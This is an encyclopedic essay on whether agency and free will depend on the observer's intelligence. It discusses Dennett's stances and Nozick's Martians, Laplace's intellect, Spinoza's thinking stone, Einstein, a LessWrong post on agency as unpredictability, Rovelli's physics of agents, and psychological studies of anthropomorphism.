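# Whether Agency and Free Will Depend on the Intelligence of the Observer

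## The question and the concepts it needs

Whether agency and free will depend on the intelligence of the observer is a question in the philosophy of mind and action. It starts from a difference in how people describe machines. Someone who doesn't know how a thermostat works may say that it thinks the room is too cold and wants to warm it up. The engineer who built it knows that a strip of metal bends as it cools and closes a switch, which starts the boiler, so she can work out what the device will do at any temperature without mentioning thoughts or wants. A superior predictor, a mind that understood engineers as well as engineers understand thermostats, could do the same with her. From the state of her body and her surroundings, it could predict everything she would do on a given morning, including her choice of tea over coffee, without using the idea that she wanted tea. If the engineer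 is justified in calling the thermostat a mere device, the superior predictor would seem equally justified in calling her one.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose vocabulary much of this debate uses, found that conclusion hard to accept. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) asked whether it would not be "intolerable" if a person were a believer from one observer's point of view but not at all from a cleverer observer's. He took the example of a superior predictor from Robert Nozick, who had imagined visitors from Mars. Finding the conclusion intolerable does not refute it, and how strong a claim it makes depends on what agency and free will are and what it means for either to be relative to an observer.

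### Agency, free will and determinism

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals in the light of information. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception, which owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this conception, a being is an agent only if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. If someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still her action because she meant to turn on the light. The standard theory of action adds that her beliefs, desires or intentions must cause her movement in the right way.

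Some philosophers require much less of an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that an agent need only be a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its interactions with them according to some goal, which can be simply to continue existing. Bacteria qualify, but a thermostat does not, because it has no metabolism to maintain. On their account, no other artificial system qualifies either.

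Free will is the more demanding capacity to choose between options and control what one does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), early modern philosophers mostly agreed that it has two aspects, the freedom to do otherwise and the power to determine one's own actions. Lumen Learning's *Freedom of the Will* notes that most philosophers who write about free will today mean the control a person must have over her actions to deserve praise or blame for them. They disagree over whether this control requires that more than one future be possible when she chooses.

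Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. No one has settled whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from fatalism and predictability. Fatalism holds that certain things will happen whatever anybody does, whereas under determinism what people do is part of how later events come about. A fully deterministic world could still be unpredictable to everyone living in it, because small measurement errors grow until forecasts are useless. Some things could also be highly predictable in an undetermined world. So we could not tell whether the engineer's choices were determined or free just from how predictable her morning was.

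The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism as the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism. Incompatibilists deny this. Classical compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes and David Hume argued that the opposite of freedom is constraint. On this view, the engineer was free to take coffee if she would have taken it had she preferred it, and no constraint, such as a locked cupboard, stood in her way. Critics, including Kant and Thomas Reid, thought she must also have been able to will differently. John Locke thought that demand was confused, because asking whether a person can will what she wills assumes an endless series of acts of will, each behind the last. A classical compatibilist can therefore accept that the superior predictor foresees the engineer's choice of tea without seeing a threat to her freedom. An incompatibilist has reason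 to worry, but only to the extent that the prediction is a sign that earlier events had already fixed her choice.

A well-known early version of the superior predictor appears in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of a work that grew out of a 1795 lecture. Laplace described an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and is vast enough to analyse these data. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace applied the same principle to human choice. He held that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it, and that the belief that a choice can determine itself is "an illusion of the mind", which arises when people lose sight of their less obvious reasons.

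Laplace did not expect anyone to reach this intelligence. He thought astronomy gave a feeble idea of it, and that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, according to later mathematical work, no intelligence inside a world like ours, finite or infinite, could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. Laplace's intellect is thus a device for thought experiments, and the same entry shows how easily it can mislead. The entry describes a demon watching a person's life unfold with the condescending smile of someone watching a marionette, then notes that people are alarmed by the strings, which stand for determinism, whether or not a demon is watching. If determinism takes away free will, it does so even when nobody is watching, so the claim that agency or free will depends on the observer needs a separate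 argument.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) is the usual starting point for such an argument. Its example is a chess-playing computer whose human opponent tries to predict its next move. Dennett described three strategies for doing this, which he called stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance works from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle she could follow the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the reply came out on paper. Dennett called this a pointless and herculean labour, but one that would work. Only the physical stance would let her foresee a breakdown. For example, she could predict, without knowing any chess, that a machine full of flood water will not play.

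From the design stance she ignores the material and assumes that every part will do its job, so her predictions fail if a part breaks down. If she has the program, she can work out the move by following its instructions by hand. She can treat the parts as transistors and switches, as multipliers and dividers, or as larger components, such as one that generates strategies and another that tests their consequences.

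In the intentional stance, the opponent treats the computer as a rational agent and doesn't need to know its physics or its program. She lists its goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the starting position) and the information it has, which may include the fact that she cannot see four moves ahead. Then she works out the most rational move and predicts that the computer will make it. Her prediction can fail because the program has a flaw, because the position has no single best move, or because she is a worse player than the machine. But even when she can't settle on one move, she can rule out most of them, since only about half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering.

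Dennett reported that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was the only manageable one. He did not conclude that such a computer really had beliefs and desires. A doubter could call them "belief-analogues" and still make the same predictions.

The strategy can also be applied too freely. Dennett's later essay describes the lectern in his lecture hall as a perfectly rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that beforehand, so the talk of beliefs added no predictive power. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance gives predictions that its users often could not get any other way.

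The word "could" makes the observer relevant again. A Laplacean physicist could make those predictions another way, for both the computer and the opponent's body.

### What "relative to the observer" can mean

The sentence "agency is relative to the observer" can make a psychological claim, a claim about justification or a claim about fact.

As a claim about psychology, the thesis that agency depends on the observer means that observers who know different things will judge differently whether something is an agent. This is plainly true, as the householder and the engineer show. As a claim about justification, it means that each observer may be right to judge as she does, given her evidence. As a claim about fact, it means that something can be an agent for one observer and not for another, with no further truth about whether it is an agent. Only this last claim would make the engineer's own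 agency depend on how a more intelligent observer judged it.

The thermostat example shows that the psychological claim can hold while the factual one fails. The facts about the device are the same for both observers. Dennett jokingly granted it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, then withdrew most of them. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to other equipment, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about the room. If agency requires some grasp of what one is acting on, the thermostat is not an agent and the householder is mistaken. If agency requires only behaviour that can be predicted from the intentional stance, the thermostat is a very meagre kind of agent, and the engineer is mistaken if she denies it, because the stance would work for her too if she used it. The two definitions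 lead to opposite answers, but under either one the answer is the same for both observers.

An example from Laplace does the same for justification. One of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones. A person who knows only this should put the probability of drawing a black ball from C at 1/3. Someone who also knows that A holds white balls should put it at 1/2, and someone who knows that both A and B hold white balls can be certain of black. All three people are justified in giving different probabilities, although the colour of the balls in C never changes.

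In this example, though, the ball's colour does not depend on who is asking, while its probability does. Laplace understood probability as relative partly to our knowledge and partly to our ignorance, so his all-knowing intellect would have no use for it. The dispute about agency depends on whether agency is more like colour or probability. If it is like colour, the superior predictor could at most be ignorant of our agency or mistaken about it. If it is like probability, that predictor would see no agency in the world and would not be mistaken.

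Realists about mental states think that whether a thing is an agent depends on the thing itself, not on who observes it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they hold that it is right to ascribe beliefs and desires only to a thing that has the appropriate internal states. Instrumentalists hold that it is right whenever doing so leads to successful predictions, which raises the question of whose predictions count. In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies" of someone trying to explain and predict it, and some readers took him to mean that whether a thing is an intentional system depends on the observer. A decade later he admitted that his presentation had sometimes invited this reading, and he tried to discourage it. He now wrote that an observer is free to take up the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed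 is a perfectly objective matter. He still allowed that observers' interests make some difference. Two cultures might ascribe different beliefs to the same person, but how well each scheme predicted that person's behavior would still be a matter of fact.

### What makes one observer cleverer than another

The phrase "a cleverer observer" also fails to distinguish between differences in information about a system, in computing power, and in concepts or purposes. Writers on the subject often conflate these.

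The people guessing at the urns differ only in the information they have. The designers of the chess program have all the information they need about it because they wrote it, but they lack the computing power to work through it before the next move is due. Laplace's intellect needs both the data and a mind vast enough to analyse them, which he listed as separate requirements. He also remarked that two people with the same data may reach different results, especially on complicated questions.

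An observer's purposes can change while their intelligence stays the same. Dennett pointed out that one can take the intentional stance towards the chess computer as its opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman, and can switch between them without contradicting oneself. One person could fill all three roles and be equally intelligent in each. An observer's concepts can also vary independently. Someone who had never heard of chess, but had unlimited patience and a complete wiring diagram, could predict every character the machine would print without knowing that the last of them meant checkmate.

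Each of these differences would support a different conclusion. If the chess program counts as an agent only because its designers cannot calculate its moves in time, it will stop being one when they have a fast enough computer. If it counts as an agent because of the purpose someone has in dealing with it, agency depends on the observer but hardly on the observer's intelligence. A mind of unlimited power playing a game would have the same reason as anyone else to think about what its opponent was trying to do. Any argument from the superior predictor has to specify which advantage that predictor has, because a mind that knows and can calculate everything may still lack a concept or have no occasion to use it.

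### Agency, intelligence, free will and moral status

People can make four different judgements about something: that it is an agent, that it is intelligent, that it has free will, and that it has moral status. Intelligence is skill in solving problems and reaching goals, and it comes in degrees. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. People often make these judgements together because all four seem to be true of a healthy adult human.

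In other cases, something can have one of these properties without the others. A bacterium may be an agent on the minimal account, but nobody thinks it is clever. Dennett's chess computer could beat people, but he called its rationality "pinched and artificial". He maintained that people playing against such a machine treat it as an intentional system without deciding whether it is a moral agent, whether it is conscious, or whether its workings are determined. He also described a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Everyone can predict which way the mouse will go by crediting it with something like beliefs and desires, but it does not follow that the mouse has free will. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they care about which of their own desires move them. A mouse presumably does not, though many people still think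 it is wrong to torment one.

Moral status is also distinct from moral responsibility. A newborn matters morally but deserves no blame for anything. Even if the superior predictor showed that the engineer never chose her tea freely, it would need a further argument to justify treating her however it likes.

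## The view that agency is what the observer cannot predict

On one view, agency is nothing more than an observer's failure to predict. If so, a householder is correct to say that her thermostat wants to warm the room, an engineer is correct to call it a device, and a superior predictor is correct to call the engineer a device. The word "agent" would then work much like "stranger". Someone is a stranger only to people who haven't met him, and those who later get to know him weren't wrong to call him a stranger before.

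This view comes from the older view that people believe they are free because they don't know what causes their choices. The two are easy to confuse because ignorance plays a large part in both.

### A thinking stone and a conscious moon

In *Letter 62 (58) Spinoza to G. H. Schaller*, written in October 1674, the Dutch philosopher Spinoza answered objections to his account of free will. Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus had raised them, and Georg Hermann Schuller, whose name the translator misspelled, had passed them on.

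Spinoza called a thing free if it exists and acts only by the necessity of its own nature. He held that God is free in this sense but created things are not, because external causes determine them to exist and act in a particular way. His example was a stone that keeps moving after the push that started it. The push explains the later motion, and Spinoza held that the same is true of any individual thing, however complicated. He then asked his reader to imagine that the moving stone could think, and knew that it was trying as hard as it could to keep moving. Aware only of its own effort, it would believe that it was completely free and kept moving only because it wanted to.

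According to Spinoza, people believe they are free because they are conscious of their desires and ignorant of what caused them. An infant thinks it freely wants milk, an angry child thinks he freely wants revenge, and a drunk man thinks he is freely saying things that he will later regret. People often see the better course and follow the worse, which is evidence against this freedom. Spinoza argued that people still believe they are free because some of their desires are slight, and the thought of something else easily overrules them.

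Tschirnhaus had argued from experience that nobody could deny, without contradicting his own consciousness, that he can think he wishes to write or think he doesn't. Spinoza asked what this consciousness could be, other than the kind he had just given to the stone. He added that a man who dreams that he wishes to write cannot dream otherwise. Tschirnhaus could have answered that people have a control when awake that they lack in dreams, but dreamers seldom notice the lack, so feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control.

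Albert Einstein added an outside observer to this line of thought. In October 1930 he wrote a short statement, "About Free Will", for a book marking the seventieth birthday of the Indian poet Rabindranath Tagore, with whom he had discussed determinism that year. *Einstein and Tagore* (Home and Robinson, 1995) reprinted it in English. Einstein wrote that if the moon were conscious, it would feel sure that it was circling the earth because it had decided to, once and for all. In the same way, a being with "higher insight and more perfect intelligence" who watched people would smile at their illusion that they act from free will.

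Einstein said he could not fully demonstrate this belief, but he gave reasons for it. Inorganic nature visibly follows laws, and he saw no reason why they should stop applying to the brain. Alcohol changes people's thoughts, feelings and actions, which suggested to him that determinism covers the will too. He thought people resisted this conclusion out of self-love, since they don't like to see themselves as powerless objects.

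In *Einstein's Morality*, the physicist Woo fills in a step that Einstein left out, and credits it to Spinoza. A person sees a reliable connection between wishing for something and bringing it about by moving his body. He can't list the countless earlier causes of the wish, so he treats the wish as the start of the sequence. Woo also considers the objection that quantum mechanics makes human behaviour partly random. He replies that people can't control such randomness, so it would hardly make them responsible for anything. If he is right, some human behaviour could be unpredictable even to a perfect intelligence without being any freer.

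Spinoza and Einstein both thought that the ordinary belief in free will is false. Einstein's superior being sees that it is false but doesn't make it false, so on this view freedom depends on the observer no more than the colour of the balls in Laplace's urn does. Neither denied that people act towards goals. Spinoza's infant, for example, really does want milk. Spinoza even granted that people have free will, if this means only that nothing forces them to act against their will.

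### The baffling computer and the beaten player

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, posted in 2018 or earlier on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, goes further than Spinoza and Einstein. It treats agency as the capacity to act and make choices, and speculates that in many cases agency is "a manifestation of the observer's inability to explain and predict the agent's actions".

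The author begins with a computer that behaves strangely. The user has no idea why, and often feels that a hostile intelligence is working against him. He may swear at the machine or even hit it. The programmer who wrote the software sees the same behaviour as a bug and sets about fixing or documenting it. Similarly, a video game player at first finds some computer-controlled characters smart and others stupid, but the more she plays and the better she can predict them, the less like agents they all seem.

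Unpredictability alone would be a poor explanation, because people can know that something is random. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can't foresee the next toss, but she can predict that about half of a long series will be heads. The author has in mind what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which a person can't make any useful prediction, even a probabilistic one. A tornado can produce this state in someone trying to escape it. If he keeps guessing wrongly where it will go and ending up in its path, it may seem to be coming after him on purpose.

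People can also look like this to each other. A nurse told the author that nurses learn not to get upset with difficult patients and to treat them more like an algorithm that needs debugging. Parents of young children get similar advice. The author suspects that anyone who could see completely into her own mind would ascribe much less agency to herself, probably because the concept would no longer be useful to her. In the discussion below the post, the author extends this to everyone: "To a superintelligence, we are CPUs without agency." ("CPU" is gamers' slang for a computer-controlled opponent.) Omega, the predictor in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, would see people the same way.

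A commenter gave the most persuasive example in the discussion. Soon after the fighting game *Brawl* came out, he could easily beat all his friends, and he entered a local tournament. His first opponent was the best player in his state, and he landed only one light hit in two games. He kept practising, often with this champion, and playing his friends became a chore because he only had to put them in situations where he knew how they would react. If he threw one of them off a ledge, he waited for the jump and punished it. It felt like playing against the computer. He still couldn't reliably beat the champion, and one day he asked for advice. The champion showed him a replay and told him that he played "like a robot, in a bad way". The commenter, too, reacted to certain situations in the same way every time, though his habits were less obvious than his friends'.

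The story supports a bolder argument than the post's guess. The player had the same habits whoever he was facing. His friends saw a formidable opponent, while the champion saw a mechanism that always gave the same output for the same input. Each description worked for the people who used it. Someone who understood the champion as well as the champion understood the player could see the champion as a mechanism too, and so on for every player, however good. If every agent would look like a mechanism to some possible observer, and that observer could do without the idea of agency, the idea may describe only the gap between a thing's complexity and how much of it an observer understands. The post's author accepted this conclusion, writing that agency is relative to the observer and that there is no absolute difference between true and apparent agency.

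The champion is also a better test than the programmer of whether agency depends on the observer's intelligence. The programmer may be no cleverer than the user who swears at the computer, since her advantage is mostly information that he lacks. The champion and his opponent had watched the same matches, but the champion was better at finding patterns in them, which is closer to a difference in intelligence.

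A reader asked whether the theory was just Dennett's intentional stance. The author agreed that the two were similar but thought "stance" was the wrong word, because people don't choose to explain things in terms of goals and choices. They fall into it, often without noticing, when they fail to predict. Dennett's chess player also differs in using the idea of agency to make predictions, since treating the computer as rational lets her rule out most of its legal moves. In the post, people resort to the idea because they have no predictions. A stronger version of the theory, borrowed partly from Dennett, would be that a thing is an agent for an observer when she can predict it only by its goals. People would still be automatons to a superior predictor, and this version would explain why anyone bothers to talk about goals.

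One commenter proposed a more exact version using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. On this proposal, people assign a mind to a thing when its Kolmogorov complexity is higher than that of its goal. For example, "It is trying to checkmate me" is much shorter than a description of every circuit in a chess computer. The commenter meant this to explain how humans, as primates, come to see minds. But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on the observer's intelligence, apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. A superintelligence that compared the two descriptions would also find the goal shorter, though it might not need the shorter description. This version therefore gives less support to the claim that agency is relative than it first seems to.

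### Agents in physics

The post is about how things seem to people, but the physicist Carlo Rovelli reaches a similar view without any psychology. In *Agency in Physics* (2020), he starts from the fact that we think of agents as independent and able to act in different ways, although they are physical systems that obey the same laws as everything else. He argues that calling something an agent is partly a choice about how to describe events. Any description has to begin somewhere, and the agent is the system whose own physical causes we leave out.

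Rovelli's example is a gas that gets hotter under compression. A person may compress it by pushing a piston, or a wind may compress it by driving air down a mountainside. A physicist who only wants to know what happens to the gas can call both of them agents, because she isn't asking what made them push. She can also avoid the word, because "if an agent compresses the gas, it heats up" gives her the same predictions as "whenever something compresses the gas, it heats up".

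The word has narrower uses too, and Rovelli sorts them by what lies behind the agent's behaviour.

| Kind of agent | What lies behind its behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External | Anything at all, because the account disregards it | A meteorite, in a study of the Moon's surface |
| Internal | Complex internal workings that we could reconstruct | A computer that controls a door |
| Random | Workings that are genuinely a matter of chance | Quantum theory can supply cases |
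| Independent | Internal workings too complex for us to reconstruct | A man who decides whether to open the door |
| Supernatural | Nothing that follows physical laws, even laws of chance | None, since it would contradict current physics |

Rovelli counts the man as an independent agent only because his workings are too complex "for us". A superior predictor could reconstruct those workings, so for that predictor the man would be an internal agent. Rovelli puts a chess-playing computer in the same class, because its rules are enough to account for the move it chooses. This result is milder than the one in the LessWrong post, because the man would lose his independence but would still be an agent and would still choose. He would stop being an agent only for a predictor that followed every particle and left out no physical links. Rovelli thinks that agency makes no sense at that level, except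 as a metaphor.

He then expresses this idea mathematically. Suppose an agent acts at some time between *t*<sub>a</sub> and *t*<sub>b</sub>, and has *N* alternatives. *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the history of the macroscopic world if the agent takes alternative *i*. A macroscopic description includes things like whether the door is open, but not the position of each molecule. All *N* histories are the same before *t*<sub>a</sub> and differ after *t*<sub>b</sub>. Determinism allows this because many arrangements of particles fit the same macroscopic description, and small differences among them can grow into large ones. Anyone who sees which of the *N* histories takes place gains *I* = log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of information. For example, an observer gains one bit by seeing whether the man opens the door or leaves it shut.

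Rovelli argues that this information comes from a rise in entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit a macroscopic state. In his model, the agent is a warm body at temperature *T*<sub>a</sub>, and the world is a cooler one at temperature *T*<sub>w</sub>, made up of *N* parts. They interact occasionally, and an average interaction passes a little heat, *Q*, from the agent to one part. For a while that part has more energy than the others, so the interaction has selected one of *N* alternatives. Entropy rises by about Δ*S* = *Q*/*T*<sub>w</sub> − *Q*/*T*<sub>a</sub>, and the information can't exceed this rise. If the two temperatures are equal, Δ*S* is zero and there can be no choice. For a choice between two alternatives, the agent's excess heat energy must be much greater than the average energy of a single microscopic motion in the world around it.

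In a deterministic world, the information would be new only to an observer who sees just the macroscopic state. Someone who knew where every particle was could have worked out in advance which part would receive the heat, so they would learn nothing by watching. The model therefore makes precise how an act can settle something for one observer but not for another.

It also shows how little Rovelli requires of an agent. A warm body that loses heat to a cooler one has no goals and doesn't use information. Rovelli notes that a real agent may calculate possible futures from its memories and values, be subject to chance, or simply be too complicated to follow. He regards how much each contributes as irrelevant to physics. That may be so, but people who call the man an agent and the wind a mere cause mean that the man calculates in this way and the wind doesn't. An account that leaves out this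 difference explains why agents seem independent of what came before them, but not what makes them agents.

Rovelli also disagrees with Einstein that a superior being would be right to smile at our belief in free will. He holds that our sense of an open future is accurate, because the macroscopic past is fixed and the macroscopic future depends on what happens in people's brains. What we can observe affects which macroscopic description we use. But Rovelli also requires that the description's variables allow approximate predictions without any information the description omits, and whether they do depends on the world.

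### Coin flips, a food-seeking robot and predictable mistakes

Several readers of the LessWrong post pointed out that coins and dice are unpredictable, yet hardly anyone takes them for agents. The author distinguished known randomness from having no usable prediction to deal with such cases. One reader illustrated the distinction with a picnic. Forecasters can't be certain about the weather, but their probabilities are good enough to plan a picnic by, and nobody can produce similar probabilities for the conversation there. Another reader thought that what mattered was a sense of not understanding, since people feel they understand coins. A third suggested that a thing seems like an agent when predictions about it are clearly better than chance but can't be made perfect and sometimes go badly wrong.

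The third suggestion fits chess opponents and difficult patients better than the original theory does. But it doesn't explain agency by the observer's ignorance alone, because it also requires the thing's behaviour to have a pattern the observer can partly follow. That pattern is a feature of the thing, and a more intelligent observer would presumably see it more clearly.

The tornado led to the longest dispute. A reader objected that a tornado wouldn't follow anyone by chance, so if it kept following a person who was trying to get away, that would be real evidence that something was steering it. The author replied with a case in which the person's own movements disturb the air and so change the tornado's path. Unless the person could work this out, he would attribute agency to the weather, when the only agency involved, if any, was his own. The reader thought this so improbable that it could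 happen only in the author's imagination. A more serious problem is that the reply describes someone who is wrong to take a tornado for an agent. On a purely relative view he couldn't be wrong, because a tornado he can't predict is an agent for him, and there is no further fact for him to have missed. The words "if any" lessen this problem but don't remove it.

The same reader offered a test that doesn't refer to observers. A bumper sticker follows its car, iron filings follow a magnet, objects near a planet follow the planet, and a dog follows its master, but only the dog spends its own energy to follow. The reader used this difference to separate purposeful behavior from the rest, and accepted that the line might be fuzzy. The test is too broad as it stands, because a boiler also spends energy. Still, it classifies the dog the same way whether the observer is a child, a vet or a superior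 predictor.

A programmer in the discussion had written a simulated robot that predictably finds and eats virtual particles of food. He knows exactly how it works, but was "quite willing to say it has agency", which he considered limited but of the same sort as human agency. If the theory described how everyone uses the word, he should have been the least likely person to say this. Another reader argued similarly that knowing how humans work doesn't stop them behaving as agents. The reply was that the question is whether agency is a good abstraction for someone who knows everything about a complex system. Programmers write goals into software, but they rarely think of their code as having a human-like capacity to act. According to this reply, the robot is an agent only in the sense that it is sometimes useful to model it as one.

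The dispute is about whether a concept can be true of something even if the observer doesn't need it. The programmer doesn't need to think of his robot as looking for food, since he could trace the code line by line. But he can still see that it turns towards food, wherever the food is, and that it would turn elsewhere if the food moved. The post gives reasons to think that a superintelligence wouldn't need the concept of agency. It doesn't argue that the concept would therefore be untrue of what the superintelligence observes, which the relative view requires.

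The programmer also had the best objection to the story of the beaten player, which was that the player was predictably wrong. If he had been predictably right, and the champion had understood and approved of his strategy, the champion would hardly have called him a robot. Two strong chess players can often foresee each other's best replies without either of them seeming mechanical. The champion had noticed that the player kept making the same response even though it kept getting him punished. This failure to adjust to what was happening was a fact about the player, and his friends could have noticed it too if they had been better at the game. On this reading, the champion's skill let him find a limit to the player's agency that already existed.

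A similar comment said that someone who knows what she will do tends to see it as mechanical if she dislikes it, but as her own choice if she thinks it's a great idea. This is a problem for the prediction that complete introspection would make people feel like automatons, because she can predict herself equally well in both cases. Another reader thought the feeling of agency arises because a person deciding what to do can consider several thoughts about what she will do, and whichever one she settled on would become true as a result. On this view, she would have the feeling even if she knew a great deal about how her brain works.

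The longest criticism in the discussion was that the post conflates agency, intelligence and personhood. Someone whose moves are easy to predict looks stupid, but he can still act and make choices, which is how the post defines agency. A pendulum is also predictable, but it doesn't look stupid, because nobody credits it with beliefs or goals. The critic suggested that people see intelligence when they are uncertain about individual moves and those moves succeed. On this view, AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, would seem intelligent even to its programmers while they played against it. This also explains why the video-game characters seem duller, meaning less intelligent, once a player can predict them.

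Another reader had felt something like agency in software that was working perfectly. He had told the text editor Emacs to replace "blue" with "red", and it also changed "Blue" to "Red" and "BLUE" to "RED". He thought that evolution had made people too quick to see agency in dangerous or unpleasant things, since missing a real agent does more harm than imagining one. On his view, an agent represents the world and plans ahead for a goal, and its complexity surprises us as a result. The author thought that the surprise comes first, and that we then attribute the other traits to whatever surprised us. This is a plausible account of how people react to a storm or a crashed computer, and psychologists can test it.

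### Experiments on unpredictability and perceived minds

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) studied why people anthropomorphise computers, pets and gods, crediting them with human capacities and experiences. They proposed that one reason is effectance motivation, the basic wish to master one's surroundings. Nicholas Epley, one of the psychologists, gives an example in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. A driver whose car starts makes no inferences about it, but if it won't start, she attributes a mind to it and gets angry with it. In one study, the team compared how people thought about predictable and unpredictable products, and concluded that effectance motivation increases anthropomorphism.

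This supports the post's account of the baffling computer, but "human capacities and experiences" covers much more than agency. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) noted that in earlier work, people's ratings of a thing's agency and of its capacity for experience rose and fell together, and responded similarly to the wish for mastery and the wish for company. They suspected that the wish for mastery draws attention to agency in particular, and the wish for company to emotion and experience, and they set out to test this. The earlier results can't show that unpredictability makes people see agency specifically, because they fit equally well with a general tendency to treat a baffling gadget as a person.

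The comparison between gadgets varied the predictability of the product but not the intelligence of the observer, so it is relevant to the swearing computer user but hardly at all to Einstein's superior being. No experiment of this kind could show that agency itself depends on the observer. Similarly, if psychologists found that people see more faces in blurred photographs than in sharp ones, they would not have shown that the faces in the sharp photographs are unreal.

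In *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, Ebert and Wegner (2011) looked at free will instead of agency. They suggested that people believe in free choice partly because they attribute randomness in behaviour to it. In their first experiment, participants prompted to perform a random sequence of actions experienced their behaviour as more freely chosen. This result doesn't fit neatly with the LessWrong post, whose author held that randomness doesn't look like agency to someone who expects it. These participants were following a prompt to act randomly, yet they felt freer. Perhaps free will and agency differ here, and a lack of pattern suggests freedom even where it doesn't suggest a goal. As "mistaking" in the title indicates, Ebert and Wegner, like Spinoza, treat the attribution as an error, which it could not be if freedom were only unpredictability to an observer.

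The psychologists Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler reported in 2010 that people think of themselves as less predictable than others. This would be surprising if how unpredictable someone seems depended only on how little the observer knows, because people know far more about their own plans, habits and history than about anyone else's. Spinoza's stone suggests an explanation, since it knew more about its own effort than any bystander did but knew nothing about the push that set it moving.

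## The view that a cleverer observer could miss real agents

Even if a superior predictor had no use for the idea of agency, there could still be agents for it to see. In answer to the relative view, Dennett argued that a mind could predict every movement people make and still miss something real about them, namely that they have beliefs and desires and act on them.

### Nozick's Martians and the stockbroker

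Dennett reports Nozick's objection in *True Believers*. In it, beings of vastly superior intelligence arrive from Mars, and people are as simple to them as thermostats are to clever engineers. The Martians need neither the intentional stance nor the design stance. Where people on Wall Street see brokers, buildings and bids, they see swarms of subatomic particles. They know physics well enough to predict, days ahead, the ink marks on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. If people are not believers from the Martians' point of view, then whether anyone believes anything depends on the observer, and people count as believers only to observers with limits like ours.

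Dennett was open to this objection because he defined belief by how well the intentional stance predicts behaviour. He wanted to combine parts of two views that philosophers usually treat as rivals. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can only guess at. On the other, it is like having style or talent, which is a matter of interpretation. Dennett argued that belief is objective, but that only someone who takes the intentional stance can discern it, and only the stance's success can confirm it. On his account, a believer is simply a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively. Such a system is also an agent, because taking the stance means predicting that it will use its information to pursue its goals.

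He starts his reply by distinguishing using the stance, which is optional, from its success, which is an objective fact. Nobody has to weigh a parcel, but what the scales would show doesn't depend on whether anyone does. Similarly, the Martians don't have to treat people as agents, but if they did, their predictions would come true.

Dennett then argued that by declining, the Martians would miss a real pattern. He imagined them watching a stockbroker who decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials the phone and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But they miss the pattern if they don't see that countless other movements, even by a different person, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett compared them to someone who has studied one spark plug and doesn't realise that many different devices would fit the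 same socket and run the engine just as well.

The example is incomplete, because many things that are not agents, such as a spark plug, can be replaced by something different that does the same job. Dennett added that at some points in social life, what happens next depends only on whether people believe or want a certain thing, and not on their other similarities or differences. Suppose the broker's client wants the shares. She can tell the broker by letter, by telephone or with a nod, and he will place the order. If the line is busy he will ring again, and if she changes her mind he will stop. Messages with almost nothing physical in common have the same effect on him, and he gets to the same result by different movements. These abilities, which a spark plug lacks, are the part of the pattern that makes him an agent.

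### Mrs Gardner's telephone call

Dennett's other example is a contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

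The Martian makes the same prediction with far more work. It has to calculate, for example, that the car will slow at an intersection five miles away and so avoid another car, whose course the Martian has followed over hundreds of metres. The Earthling knows none of this, so it would look like magic to the Martian that the Earthling knew the person who got out to buy the wine would get back in.

Dennett compared the Martian's amazement with belief in fate. His essay opens with Somerset Maugham's tale of a servant who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night. Fatalists think that some things will happen whatever people do to avoid them. Dennett thought they were wrong but almost right. For example, the caller wants to be home for dinner, so he will probably get there despite red lights, detours and a queue in the shop.

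When Dennett gave the paper in Oxford, a member of the audience pointed out that the Martian could include the Earthling in its calculations. It would then foresee the Earthling's prediction, and nothing would surprise it. Dennett agreed, but replied that the Martian would still be baffled by how the Earthling, which it saw only as a mechanism, had produced a true sentence about the car with so little access to the events the Martian had needed to know about.

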